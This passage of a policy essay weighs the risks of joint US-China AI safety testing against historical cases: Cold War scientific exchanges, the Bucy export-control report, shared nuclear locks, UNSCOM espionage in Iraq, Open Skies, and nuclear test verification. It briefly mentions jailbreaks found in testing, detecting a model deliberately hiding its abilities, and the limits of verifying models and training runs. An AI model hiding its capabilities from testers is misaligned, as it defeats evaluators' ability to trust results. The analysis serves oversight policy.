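It is much weaker for biology, because the facts about how a pathogen spreads do not go out of date when a company releases a new model. To test whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, experts have to write questions and correct answers about the steps where most people would fail. That document would be dangerous even without AI. A government with large laboratories may already know most of what it contains, so the greater worry is that more officials and contractors would have copies, and that one might reach a group without any laboratories, which would benefit neither Washington nor Beijing.

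A partner that learns of an unfixed software flaw in a joint test can use it the next day. The flaw usually loses most of its value once the manufacturer fixes it and customers install the repair, but that could take weeks or years. Sharing an accurate copy of a real network poses a similar risk, because the owner cannot redesign the network after every test.

### What the weaker side fears

A joint test can expose the secrets of a country that is behind, although leaks usually worry the country that is ahead. When Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3 on their own, they could measure what the model did but had to guess why. In a joint test with China, they could ask its developers why the model kept failing, and the answers would show which problems Chinese companies had not yet solved.

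If American testers ran a Chinese model on its developer's own systems, they might learn which chips it used, how many it needed for each attempt and where those chips were. Triolo told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centers with advanced Nvidia chips, and Washington could use the test results to decide which data centers to restrict next. The testers might also check the logs for signs that the developer had trained the model on answers from Claude or GPT, a practice called distillation. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, wrote in July that sanctions would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to theft. A Chinese official would therefore have good reason to ask whether logs shared for a safety test could be used in a sanctions case.

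The stronger side has a similar fear about safeguards. If a joint test found a reliable jailbreak in a popular American model, the partner would have a method that worked on millions of people's accounts until the company fixed the flaw.

Either government could protect itself by offering only older models that outsiders have already tested. It would reveal very little, but the other side would learn almost nothing about the models that worry it.

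## Technology transfer through Cold War scientific exchanges

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged scientists for most of the Cold War, and American officials often worried that the Soviets were using the visits to collect military technology. Two official American studies, published in 1976 and 1982, examined how a rival acquires technology. Members of the 1982 panel also saw classified intelligence, so they could compare these worries with what the intelligence agencies knew.

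### Who travelled and why

The American and Soviet academies of sciences began exchanging researchers in 1959. Each academy largely chose which of its own scientists to send, so the visitors were not always the most distinguished. A separate program, run on the American side by the International Research and Exchanges Board (IREX), was for graduate students and young university teachers. The governments became more directly involved in May 1972, when they signed an agreement on cooperation in science and technology during President Nixon's summit in Moscow. This and similar agreements covered fields such as plasma physics, in which Soviet scientists were strong. By the early 1980s, several thousand Soviet citizens a year were entering the United States on exchanges.

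The Soviet government wanted Western technology from the exchanges. The American government's aims were mainly diplomatic, though it also hoped to learn what Soviet laboratories could do. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), foreign policy influenced the design of the exchanges far more than fear of losing technology did. Many of the Americans who travelled through IREX studied the Soviet Union itself, such as its history or politics, while Soviet visitors tended to come for science and engineering. Both sides could therefore be satisfied with the program even though most of the useful technical knowledge went to the Soviet Union.

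In January 1982, Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that the exchanges had mostly "not been reciprocal" and that the Soviets were exploiting them in a centrally directed effort. Outside critics agreed, but many wanted to reform the exchanges rather than end them. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Academic Exchanges No Longer Should Favor Moscow* proposed that a bipartisan committee assess the risks of any new scientific exchange before it began, but accepted that American specialists benefited from seeing the Soviet Union for themselves.

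### The Bucy report

The Pentagon's director of research and engineering had already asked for a study of technology exports. The Defense Science Board responded with *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the study. Most contributors were executives from companies such as Boeing, General Electric and Intel, who worked alongside officials from the Defense Department, the CIA and elsewhere. The Pentagon had wanted them to identify every technology that deserved the strongest protection, but they studied four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments, and solid-state devices such as computer chips) and believed that studying more would not change their main findings.

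The task force's central claim was that a country gains much more from learning how to design and manufacture a product than from buying one. It found that taking products apart rarely revealed current methods. A Soviet engineer who took apart an American chip could trace its circuits, but he could not see how long the factory had heated the silicon or what the staff changed when a batch failed. The task force called "the detail of how to do things" the essence of a technology, and thought a company was unlikely to pass this on by accident because it was so hard to learn. Scholars use the term "tacit know-how" for the part of a skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down.

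Subcommittees for the four industries each rated 17 ways of transferring technology. All four gave the highest rating to these:

- turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run
- licenses that include extensive teaching
- joint ventures
- technical exchanges with ongoing contact

All four rated trade exhibits, commercial literature and ordinary product sales among the lowest routes. Consulting and engineering documents came in between. The receiver generally learned more when the donor taught more actively. Typically, the receiver would ask a question, try out the answer, run into a new problem and ask again, a cycle that could last several years.

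The task force therefore wanted the government to tighten controls on teaching and loosen them on most finished products. The export office was receiving more than 200 license requests a day, about a tenth of them for Communist countries, and seemed to give a simple sale as much attention as a contract to train Soviet engineers. The task force also had little faith in a buyer's promise to use know-how only for civilian purposes, since the seller could never take the know-how back. It wanted to keep controls on products with direct military uses and on any technology that gave the buyer a sudden leap forward, but officials could approve smaller advances that the buyer would soon make anyway.

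These findings rested mainly on the experience of the people involved, who knew a great deal about how factories acquire new skills but worked for companies that would benefit from freer product sales. The task force admitted its ranking was "obviously arbitrary", though it thought the close agreement between the four subcommittees was significant. The ratings describe how well each route could transfer technology, not how much the Soviet Union had obtained through it.

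The task force did not study scientific exchanges between governments and left them out of its ranking, though it thought they could obviously transfer technology and wanted officials to monitor them closely. The closest item it ranked was technical exchange with ongoing contact, which meant dealings between companies and foreign customers. The Bucy report is therefore better evidence about industrial training than about what a visiting physicist learns.

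### How a short list became 700 pages

Congress adopted much of Bucy's approach in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies. The law's three priorities, taken almost word for word from the report, were arrays of design and manufacturing know-how, "keystone" equipment such as the one special machine that completes a production line, and products that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance instructions.

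Bucy's task force had hoped that focusing on know-how would give officials less to control. But by 1982, the list of critical technologies was about 700 pages long and included techniques that ordinary companies in several parts of the world used to make solar cells and magnets. The list was secret, so a researcher without clearance could not check whether the government considered her work critical. The National Academies panel found it too unwieldy to guide controls on scientific communication and recommended cutting it drastically.

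The panel also noticed that agencies lacked enough people who could compare American and Soviet abilities in a given field. An official who cannot judge a request can stay out of trouble by refusing it. Officials who maintain a list of AI testing methods too sensitive to share could likewise add methods they cannot judge, especially if they get blamed for leaks but not for missed opportunities.

### How much leaked through science

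The panel had 19 members under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. They included university scientists, a former director of the National Security Agency and William Perry, who had recently run the Pentagon's research. The Defense Department helped sponsor the panel. The panel's instructions suggested artificial intelligence as one of the fields it might examine. The intelligence agencies gave the whole panel three secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances attended two more.

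The National Academies panel concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American military technology, but very little of it through open science. The main figures came from Senate testimony by Admiral Bobby Inman, the deputy director of the CIA. He said that Soviet and East European intelligence organizations had obtained about 70% of the militarily significant technology, by both open and secret methods. Most of the rest came from legal purchases and publications. Only "a small percentage" came from scientists and students, and the panel gave no more precise number.

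These categories may overlap. Soviet intelligence services screened exchange candidates and gave some of them tasks, so information a visitor collected in an American laboratory might count as either an intelligence success or a scientific leak. The 70% also includes material that intelligence officers collected openly, so the share stolen by spies is smaller.

The panel acknowledged that little was known about the harm done by technology losses. The committee responsible for combining the agencies' information on these losses had received that task only in late 1981. To prove that an exchange had done harm, an analyst would have to trace information from an American laboratory to the Soviet Union, then into a Soviet design and finally into a weapon that it improved. The agencies had plenty of evidence of Soviet attempts to get technology, but only fragmentary evidence of the military results.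 They had documented some serious losses, none of which involved open scientific communication.

*Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982) gives examples of misconduct by visitors. Some had studied subjects outside their agreed field or tried to evade travel restrictions, and one or two had taken part in clearly illegal intelligence work. The memorandum reports no evidence that any of these episodes had significant consequences. It also says the agencies were sometimes too suspicious. Some intelligence officials considered it a warning sign if a visitor spent too long in the library, though most American researchers would have looked suspect by that standard.

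Government screening may be one reason so little leaked. An interagency committee formally reviewed about 7% of the programs it screened and found significant problems with about a third of those, or roughly 2% of the total. It usually suggested changes to the visitor's program or itinerary and let the exchange proceed. The panel's finding therefore applies to exchanges that already had some protection, and unrestricted access might have produced a worse result.

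The United States also learned from the exchanges. Deutch and colleagues mentioned "significant intelligence reporting" on Soviet military technology from American participants. They found that information flowed more evenly when the visitors were senior scientists than when they were less skilled. The full panel wanted the host country to invite at least half the visitors in the academies' program, based on their publications and other signs of ability. It also wanted the right to cancel the program if the other side sent different people or used the program for spying. Countries planning a joint AI test could adopt both rules.

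The National Academies panel still treated long working visits to laboratories as a serious risk, because visitors who watched and took part in the work could learn methods that would never appear in a published paper. The panel said this was a leading concern of the intelligence agencies. Bucy's task force had reached much the same view from studying factories.

In September 1985 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which left the results of fundamental research unrestricted where possible. If the government needed to control results for national security, it had to classify them. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excluded proprietary research and industrial design and production. The government could therefore leave most university science open while protecting the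 industrial know-how that had worried Bucy.

### Sharing locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States also deliberately shared the basic designs of permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These locks stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States wanted Soviet weapons to have them because an unauthorized launch could kill as many Americans as one ordered by Moscow.

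Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied this case and others in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that whether a country can safely share such technology depends largely on how complex it is. If the device is simple, one side can describe the general idea and the other side's engineers can work out the rest. The early locks were this simple, and Bucknall and colleagues note that the Americans could explain them without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

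Complex devices are harder to share because the recipient needs tacit know-how as well as a description. Later locks, for example, were built more closely into the weapon, so an expert could hardly explain how to install one without discussing the warhead's design. According to Ding, scientists from the two countries in such cases need enough trust and experience of working together to pass on the safety know-how without revealing weapons secrets.

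RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives more credit to earlier contact between experts, even in the Soviet case. Ding's explanation seems more likely for the first locks, because the academies had been exchanging scientists for only a few years by then and were not sending weapons designers. But contact may well have mattered more later. According to RAND, a lack of contact made it harder to share the locks with China and Pakistan, even though other circumstances tended to favor sharing. American officials also worried that better locks might encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to ready for use.

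Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to nuclear cooperation and was "eager to learn". About ten years ago, the U.S. and Chinese governments jointly opened a nuclear security center outside Beijing. Their official work on nuclear security has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear-risk organization that helped run an unofficial meeting of experts at the center in July 2026. If Ding is right, such meetings are worth continuing even when they produce no agreement, because they maintain relationships that the two countries would need to share anything complicated.

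### What carries over to AI testing

Some lessons from testing AI are as easy to share as the early locks. The international network found that an automatic grader can be much less reliable in Japanese than in English. This takes one sentence to explain, and a Chinese institute could act on it without seeing an American model. By contrast, sharing a method for telling whether a model is deliberately hiding its abilities might require code, logs and weeks of discussion between the people who built the method and the people trying to use it. Bucy's subcommittees rated this sort of active contact highest for transferring technology.

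The Corson panel's reassuring finding applies better to academic work on AI safety than to joint tests of the newest models, because the panel concentrated on university research that scientists would normally publish. A joint test that gives a foreign institute unpublished methods and regular contact with a company's engineers is closer to the industrial exchanges in the Bucy report.

Chinese AI companies also differ from the Soviet recipients of Western technology. The Corson panel had conflicting evidence on how well the Soviet military used the technology it acquired, and saw weak incentives to innovate and poor communication between scientists. Bucy's task force thought a country could learn effectively if it had a clear goal, competent people, and the necessary equipment and supplies. Chinese AI companies clearly have the goal and the people. A shortage of advanced chips limits their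 equipment, but it would not stop them from using a better set of test instructions.

AI know-how is also easier to copy than the know-how in a jet engine factory, because much of elicitation consists of scripts and settings. Some of it is still tacit, such as the judgment needed to read a failed attempt and guess what would have made it succeed. Bucy's task force could assume that companies rarely gave away their know-how by accident, but that assumption is much less safe for know-how that someone can email.

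Bucy's advice to relax controls on most products does not fit model weights. A country that bought an American chip could use it but would still need a factory to make another, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. However, his task force also wanted to judge each product by what it enabled the buyer to do, and by that test a model that could break into computer networks would need strict control.

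The comparison with nuclear locks is also weak because AI safety techniques often make a model more capable, whereas a lock makes a weapon harder to misuse without making its explosion larger. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. This can make the model both better behaved and more useful, and a government could use it to make the model follow party ideology. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases led to more efficient designs, which are especially valuable to developers who are short of chips.

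RAND also sees a parallel with the worry about Pakistan. If China's AI became more reliable, the Chinese military might use it in more dangerous settings, where it could still fail and start a crisis. This concern is reasonable, but taken too far it would rule out almost any help with safety. The United States would have to judge whether China was likely to use the system anyway, in which case a safer version would be better for both countries.

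RAND prefers talks on subjects such as risk management and incident reporting to technical cooperation. Such talks would protect most technical secrets, and the United States might learn more from them than China would. At the start of 2025, all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing the idea.

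## Inspections used for intelligence gathering: Iraq and the Open Skies Treaty

Arms inspectors usually get closer to military secrets than visiting scientists do, because they ask to see the places a government most wants to keep closed. In Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence services used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop. Iraq shut the inspectors out after American and British air strikes in December 1998. The Open Skies Treaty allowed Russia and the United States to photograph each other's territory from the air, but American officials came to regard the Russian flights as spying. Both countries had left the treaty by the end of 2021.

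### What the inspectors did in Iraq

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Resolution 687 of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometers. It also created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find these weapons and oversee their destruction, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear program. Iraq could not freely export oil until it complied. Later that year, Resolution 715 added long-term monitoring of factories and laboratories that could be used to restart the weapons programs.

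UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it depended on governments for information and staff. Many inspectors stayed on their own governments' payrolls. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials later defended themselves by pointing out that UN resolutions explicitly called for help with intelligence. Scott Ritter, who led many of the searches for hidden weapons, told a Yale interviewer that he joined in September 1991, just after leaving the US Marine Corps, where he had been an intelligence officer (Ritter 1998). People with this background knew how to find what a government was hiding, but Iraq had reason to wonder whom they worked for.

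The inspections achieved a great deal. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 metric tons of chemical agents. In 1996 it oversaw the demolition of Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had made biological agents. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), American investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had no such weapons left and had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq had secretly destroyed some weapons itself and sanctions had cut its income, so the inspectors don't deserve all the credit. Luck also helped, since Iraq concealed most of its biological program for years and much of the detail came out only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995.

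### Two ways of listening

Iraqi security officers used radios to coordinate hiding documents and equipment from inspectors, and UNSCOM decided to listen in. According to *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999), inspectors in 1996 and 1997 carried ordinary commercial scanners that picked up the signals, then delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. The operation, code-named Shake the Tree, is well documented. UNSCOM's leaders knew about it, and the American government confirmed it in January 1999, after the Boston Globe and the Washington Post revealed it.

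The officers who hid weapons also guarded Saddam, so recordings that helped inspectors find a missile part could also help someone trying to overthrow him. An American official called this extra intelligence "a kind of windfall". According to the January reports, the United States gave the intelligence about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest.

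Ritter gave a harsher account. By July 1998 the system was largely automatic, and the United States could listen from a distance. Ritter told The Boston Globe that the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on the results by the time he resigned that August. Butler denied letting them take over. Both accounts may be true, because Butler could have received material that Ritter never saw. When he resigned, Ritter's main public complaint was that Washington and the Security Council no longer supported tough inspections.

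A separate operation used UNSCOM's camera system, and this was a more serious abuse because UNSCOM's leaders apparently did not know about it. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and at first inspectors had to drive out and collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the relays. The antennas intercepted microwave signals between Iraqi commanders and their troops. The intercepts were useful to American military planners but had almost nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in when an Iraqi army corps rotated its troops.

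American officials told Gellman that they had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control. They went ahead because they thought discovery was unlikely and wanted a source that did not depend on a multinational body. But an Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed coded transmissions and guessed that the Americans were eavesdropping from UN headquarters. The British intercepted the agent's message and, in May 1997, asked the US National Security Agency to explain. According to Gellman's sources, the agency gave no explanation.

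The evidence for the hidden antennas is strong but incomplete. Gellman relied on documents and anonymous government employees, and the administration neither confirmed nor denied the story. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, did not believe it, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found anything unusual. Butler had told the Boston Globe in January that his inspectors were "absolutely not" spies. When he heard about the antennas, he said privately that if the reports were true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

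### The December 1998 strikes

On 16 December 1998 the United States and Britain began bombing Iraq in Operation Desert Fox, after Butler reported that Iraq was obstructing inspections. Butler had withdrawn his staff for their safety. FAIR, an American media watchdog, later criticized newspapers for wrongly reporting that Iraq had expelled them. Iraq refused to let them return after the bombing.

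The most damaging allegation is that the United States used intelligence from the inspections to choose its targets. *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* (McLaughlin, 1999), published on the openly partisan World Socialist Web Site, states this as fact. Its best supporting detail is a Boston Globe report that a bomb or missile destroyed the home of the head of Saddam's personal security. The link is plausible because Shake the Tree had listened to this part of the regime. But American planners could have learned where he lived from a defector or another source, and nobody has published evidence showing which they used. The hidden antennas probably contributed little during the strikes, since Gellman's sources said the Americans had abandoned that system before the inspectors left.

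The UN suffered either way. The Christian Science Monitor's *Did US use the UN in bid to topple Saddam?* reported that, according to confidants of Secretary-General Kofi Annan, he was convinced Washington had used the eavesdropping to penetrate Saddam's security apparatus. For almost four years, no UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons, a judgment that Coe and Vaynman note rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden things so well in the past that the lack of direct evidence did not reassure analysts.

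### A second attempt in Iraq

In March 1999, a UN panel recommended a stronger monitoring system (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). That December, Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue, whereas UNSCOM's had been on loan from their governments. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, still welcomed tips from intelligence agencies but insisted that inspectors give them no information in return.

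The new rules removed the ambiguity of an inspector having two employers and made it clearer what counted as misconduct, though an inspector on a UN contract could still secretly work for a government. They also gave Blix more authority over his staff than Ekeus had in 1991, when American team leaders reported directly to Washington until he made them stop.

UNMOVIC returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. It supervised the destruction of about 70 missiles that exceeded the permitted range and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its chemical or biological programs. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway. UNMOVIC's findings were much more accurate than the intelligence that supported the invasion. Better rules had helped make the inspections sound, but the findings did not persuade the US government.

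### Photographs with permission

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let unarmed aircraft fly over each other's territory. The Soviet government refused because it considered the flights espionage and thought the Americans had more to gain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). The Americans probably did have more to gain, because Soviet society was much more closed, which made photographs of it more valuable. In 1956, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union without permission.

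President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989. The United States, Canada and 22 European countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, and it took effect in 2002. By then, American and Russian satellites could already see most of what the flights would show. European countries without satellites benefited most, and the United States expected to benefit indirectly from a calmer Europe.

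The treaty limited how much detail the sensors could capture but left almost all territory open to flights. *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019), written for a congressional hearing, lists the smallest details each type of sensor could show: 30 centimeters across for photographs and video, 50 centimeters for infrared, and three meters for radar. The sensors had to use technology that every member could buy, and any member could veto a new sensor. Inspectors certified the aircraft and sensors before use, and the Russian Foreign Ministry says the checks included the software that converted the raw data into a common format.

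Under the Open Skies Treaty, a country had to give 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived, which gave the host time to pause a sensitive exercise. After arriving, the crew presented a flight plan. If the host asked for changes because of weather or safety, the two sides had to agree within eight hours of receiving the plan, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. Officials from the host country flew with the crew. Both countries received the images, and any other member could buy copies. Members therefore knew when and where each picture was taken, and that nobody had altered it.

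Members of the Open Skies Treaty had flown 1,500 missions by October 2019. The treaty also let a country invite a flight at short notice. In 2014, Ukraine used this provision to have a team from the United States and other members observe Russian troops across the border. It called for another flight in December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait.

### Why the two powers left

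American officials grew more worried about Russian flights when Russia switched from film to digital cameras. The resolution limit did not change, but digital images are easier to enhance and combine with other data. The Stimson Center quotes General Vincent Stewart, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, as saying that this gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and critical infrastructure. William Evanina, the top US counterintelligence official, called the risk unacceptable, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*.

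Secretary of State Mike Pompeo went further in May 2020, saying that Russia appeared to be using the images to plan missile strikes on infrastructure. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*, when reporters asked for details, an assistant secretary of state said he was not at liberty to give them. The accusation could well be true, since military planners use whatever maps and pictures they have, but officials never showed the public that the flights gave Russia anything important it lacked.

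The treaty's defenders had good answers to part of this criticism. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, companies were selling satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimeters, slightly sharper than the treaty allowed. The treaty explicitly permitted countries to observe civilian infrastructure such as factories, airports and railways, and the Russian Foreign Ministry pointed out that the United States had itself insisted on including all territory. The Russian cameras were therefore collecting what the United States had agreed to show, unlike the hidden antennas in Iraq. Defenders also noted that the United States flew almost three times as many missions over Russia as Russia flew over the United States. This argument is less persuasive, because Russia had weaker satellites and might have learned more from each flight.

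The United States had a stronger complaint about access. In 2014 Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers in total, saying that a long Polish flight had endangered civil aircraft. It also barred flights within ten kilometers of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent. The treaty allowed such a ban along the border of a non-member country, but almost no other country recognized these regions as countries. In 2019 Russia refused to let an American and Canadian flight pass over a large military exercise, again citing safety.

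The Americans had retaliated in 2017 by limiting flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays at two air bases, and Russia then closed some of its airfields to them. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that the State Department raised concerns in its public reports for years but did not formally accuse Russia of a violation in them until 2018. In February 2020, Russia allowed a 505-kilometer flight over Kaliningrad, which suggests that at least this dispute was negotiable.

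The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left on 22 November. Many of its allies regretted the decision and stayed in. This created a new problem for Russia, because those allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. President Biden's administration decided in May 2021 not to rejoin, partly because it thought rejoining would send Russia the wrong message while violations continued. President Putin signed the law on Russia's withdrawal the next month, and the withdrawal took effect that December.

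### How much monitoring two rivals can bear

Coe and Vaynman offer a general explanation of why agreements like these are hard to make and keep. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons and another wants to stop it. An agreement would avoid an arms race or a war. But the state that promises not to arm must accept enough monitoring for the other to catch it cheating, and the same monitoring may reveal where its defenses are weak. An agreement is possible only if the monitored state can safely allow enough monitoring to detect cheating reliably.

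In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state gains 30 points if it arms undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it. If *p* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 30 − 50*p*, on average. This falls to zero when *p* is 0.6, so inspectors need at least a 60% chance of catching the state to deter it from cheating.

Now suppose the agreement is worth 12 points to the inspecting state, and each ten percentage points of detection gives that state military information worth 1.5 points if it breaks the agreement and attacks. At 80% detection the information is worth as much as the agreement, and any further access would make an attack the better choice. The two states can therefore agree on any level between 60% and 80%. If each ten percentage points of detection revealed information worth 3 points, the limit would fall to 40%, and no level of monitoring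 would satisfy both states, even though both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

Inspections are unnecessary if satellites or spies can already detect cheating 60% of the time. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and anyone could see them under construction, whereas limits on aircraft would have required factory inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

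The balance can also change if negotiators find a less revealing way to inspect. In the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries reached the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles after agreeing to narrower inspections, including a sensor at one factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of others.

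These cases show that the trade-off has mattered in very different periods, but they don't show how often it is the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off caused only an unknown part of that spending.

#### Iraq

The trade-off was unusually severe in Iraq. Inspectors had to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived there. The security office responsible for hiding weapons also protected him, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite Gregory Koblentz's finding that Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at sites connected with Saddam's security, and that officials worried about his security in secretly recorded meetings. American leaders usually took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq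 still had weapons.

The spying made an agreement even harder to reach. Hidden antennas that listened to army units increased what Iraq could lose by letting inspectors in, but did not help the inspectors catch Iraq cheating. In the numerical example, the antennas would raise the information Iraq lost from 1.5 points to 3 without improving detection. Even without proof of the antennas, a reasonable suspicion would have been enough to make Iraq more reluctant to agree.

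Coe and Vaynman claim that if inspections had not endangered the regime, Iraq could have accepted them, however thorough, and the 2003 war would not have happened. This claim is probably too strong. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the early 1990s, when it was still hiding weapons programs. In December 2002 it let UNMOVIC into a presidential palace within days of the inspectors' return, and the United States still invaded. An American government determined to remove Saddam may have placed little value on any agreement that left him in power. If the agreement in the example were worth only 6 points to the inspecting state instead of 12, the safe limit would drop to 40% even if inspections leaked no more than before.

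#### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty did not limit weapons, so monitoring only had to show a worried country that its neighbor was not massing troops. Images with a resolution of 30 centimeters were sharp enough for this. They also revealed little that American and Russian satellites had not already seen, so both countries could safely allow the flights. The same proposal would have exposed far more in 1955, when satellites had not yet ended Soviet secrecy. Politics also mattered, since the Soviet Union collapsed shortly before the signing. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leaders, can make agreements between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

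By 2020, American officials thought that Russia could learn more from an image of the same sharpness, and commercial satellites had reduced what the treaty offered in return. In an appendix to their paper, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that inspect each other, and find that an agreement fails if the trade-off is too severe for either state. Most of the treaty's members were still satisfied with it, but it no longer worked for the United States and Russia, whose mutual suspicion had been the reason for proposing it.

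### Inspecting something that can be copied

A joint AI test normally bans nothing, so inspectors have no banned weapon to find. The closest equivalent to cheating is a partner submitting a weaker model than the one it uses, or hiding what its model can do. Testers therefore need at least enough access to make the result believable, and at most what the model's owner can show without helping a rival too much. Copying affects both limits.

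An inspector who saw one of Saddam's palaces learned only how to attack it, whereas a partner that copies a model's weights has the model itself. The danger therefore jumps when the weights are copied, instead of growing in even steps as it does in the numerical example.

Copying also helps with inspections, because a developer can put a copy of its model on a separate computer for foreign testers to examine. The testers then don't have to enter the data center, where they might learn about its chips or see other projects. Iraq, by contrast, could not let inspectors examine a palace away from Saddam's bodyguards. The right technical barriers could further limit what testers learn about anything other than the model.

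This arrangement doesn't stop the developer from training another copy while testers study the one on the separate computer. Inspectors who identify a missile by its serial number know that it is not also somewhere else. Testers can use a digital fingerprint to prove that two model files are identical, but not that the developer's other computers are running the same file. To check that, they would need access to the working systems, which would bring back much of the risk they were trying to avoid.

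Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for missiles. UNSCOM could crush a missile and count one fewer, but after inspectors watch a developer delete a dangerous model, another copy may remain on a disk anywhere in the world. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that discovering a banned training run after the model has been trained and copied is too late to serve as a warning. He therefore considers monitoring during training, when the developer still needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. This monitoring also risks exposing secrets, because records of how a country uses its chips could reveal how quickly it can start a large project and which data centers work for its security agencies.

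Like the Russian photographs, these records could become more revealing after the inspection. Daley warns countries to consider what a rival's future AI systems might infer from data that seem harmless today. He proposes letting the inspected country check exactly what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, though he admits that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a determined government.

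The testing software needs the same scrutiny. A partner's program could record a model's scores and secretly copy other files, as the relay stations in Iraq allegedly carried camera pictures and intercepted army signals. The Open Skies members faced a simpler version of this problem and inspected one another's processing software before allowing flights.

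## Ways to test together while revealing less

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites while trying not to reveal how the bombs worked. Physicists later attempted the harder task of confirming that a warhead is genuine without looking inside it. AI testers are now trying a similar arrangement, in which protected hardware hides a model from its testers and the test questions from the model's developer.

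### Measuring each other's explosions

A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but by 1988 the US Senate had not ratified it, partly because of doubts that the United States could detect cheating. The Americans had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from tremors that reached other countries. According to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988), the State Department thought this method was accurate only to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion could look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

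The Americans preferred CORRTEX, in which technicians put a cable in a hole a few yards from the bomb and send electrical pulses along it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bomb upwards, so the pulses come back sooner. The speed at which the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. The State Department expected the method to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at the main Soviet site, though some scientists thought the error could be larger. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which did not require foreigners to work beside the bomb.

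In the Joint Verification Experiment, the two countries tried both methods on one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side first gave the other the sizes of five of its past explosions, along with geological data and rock samples from its test site. American officials had never seen Soviet figures for the size of an explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

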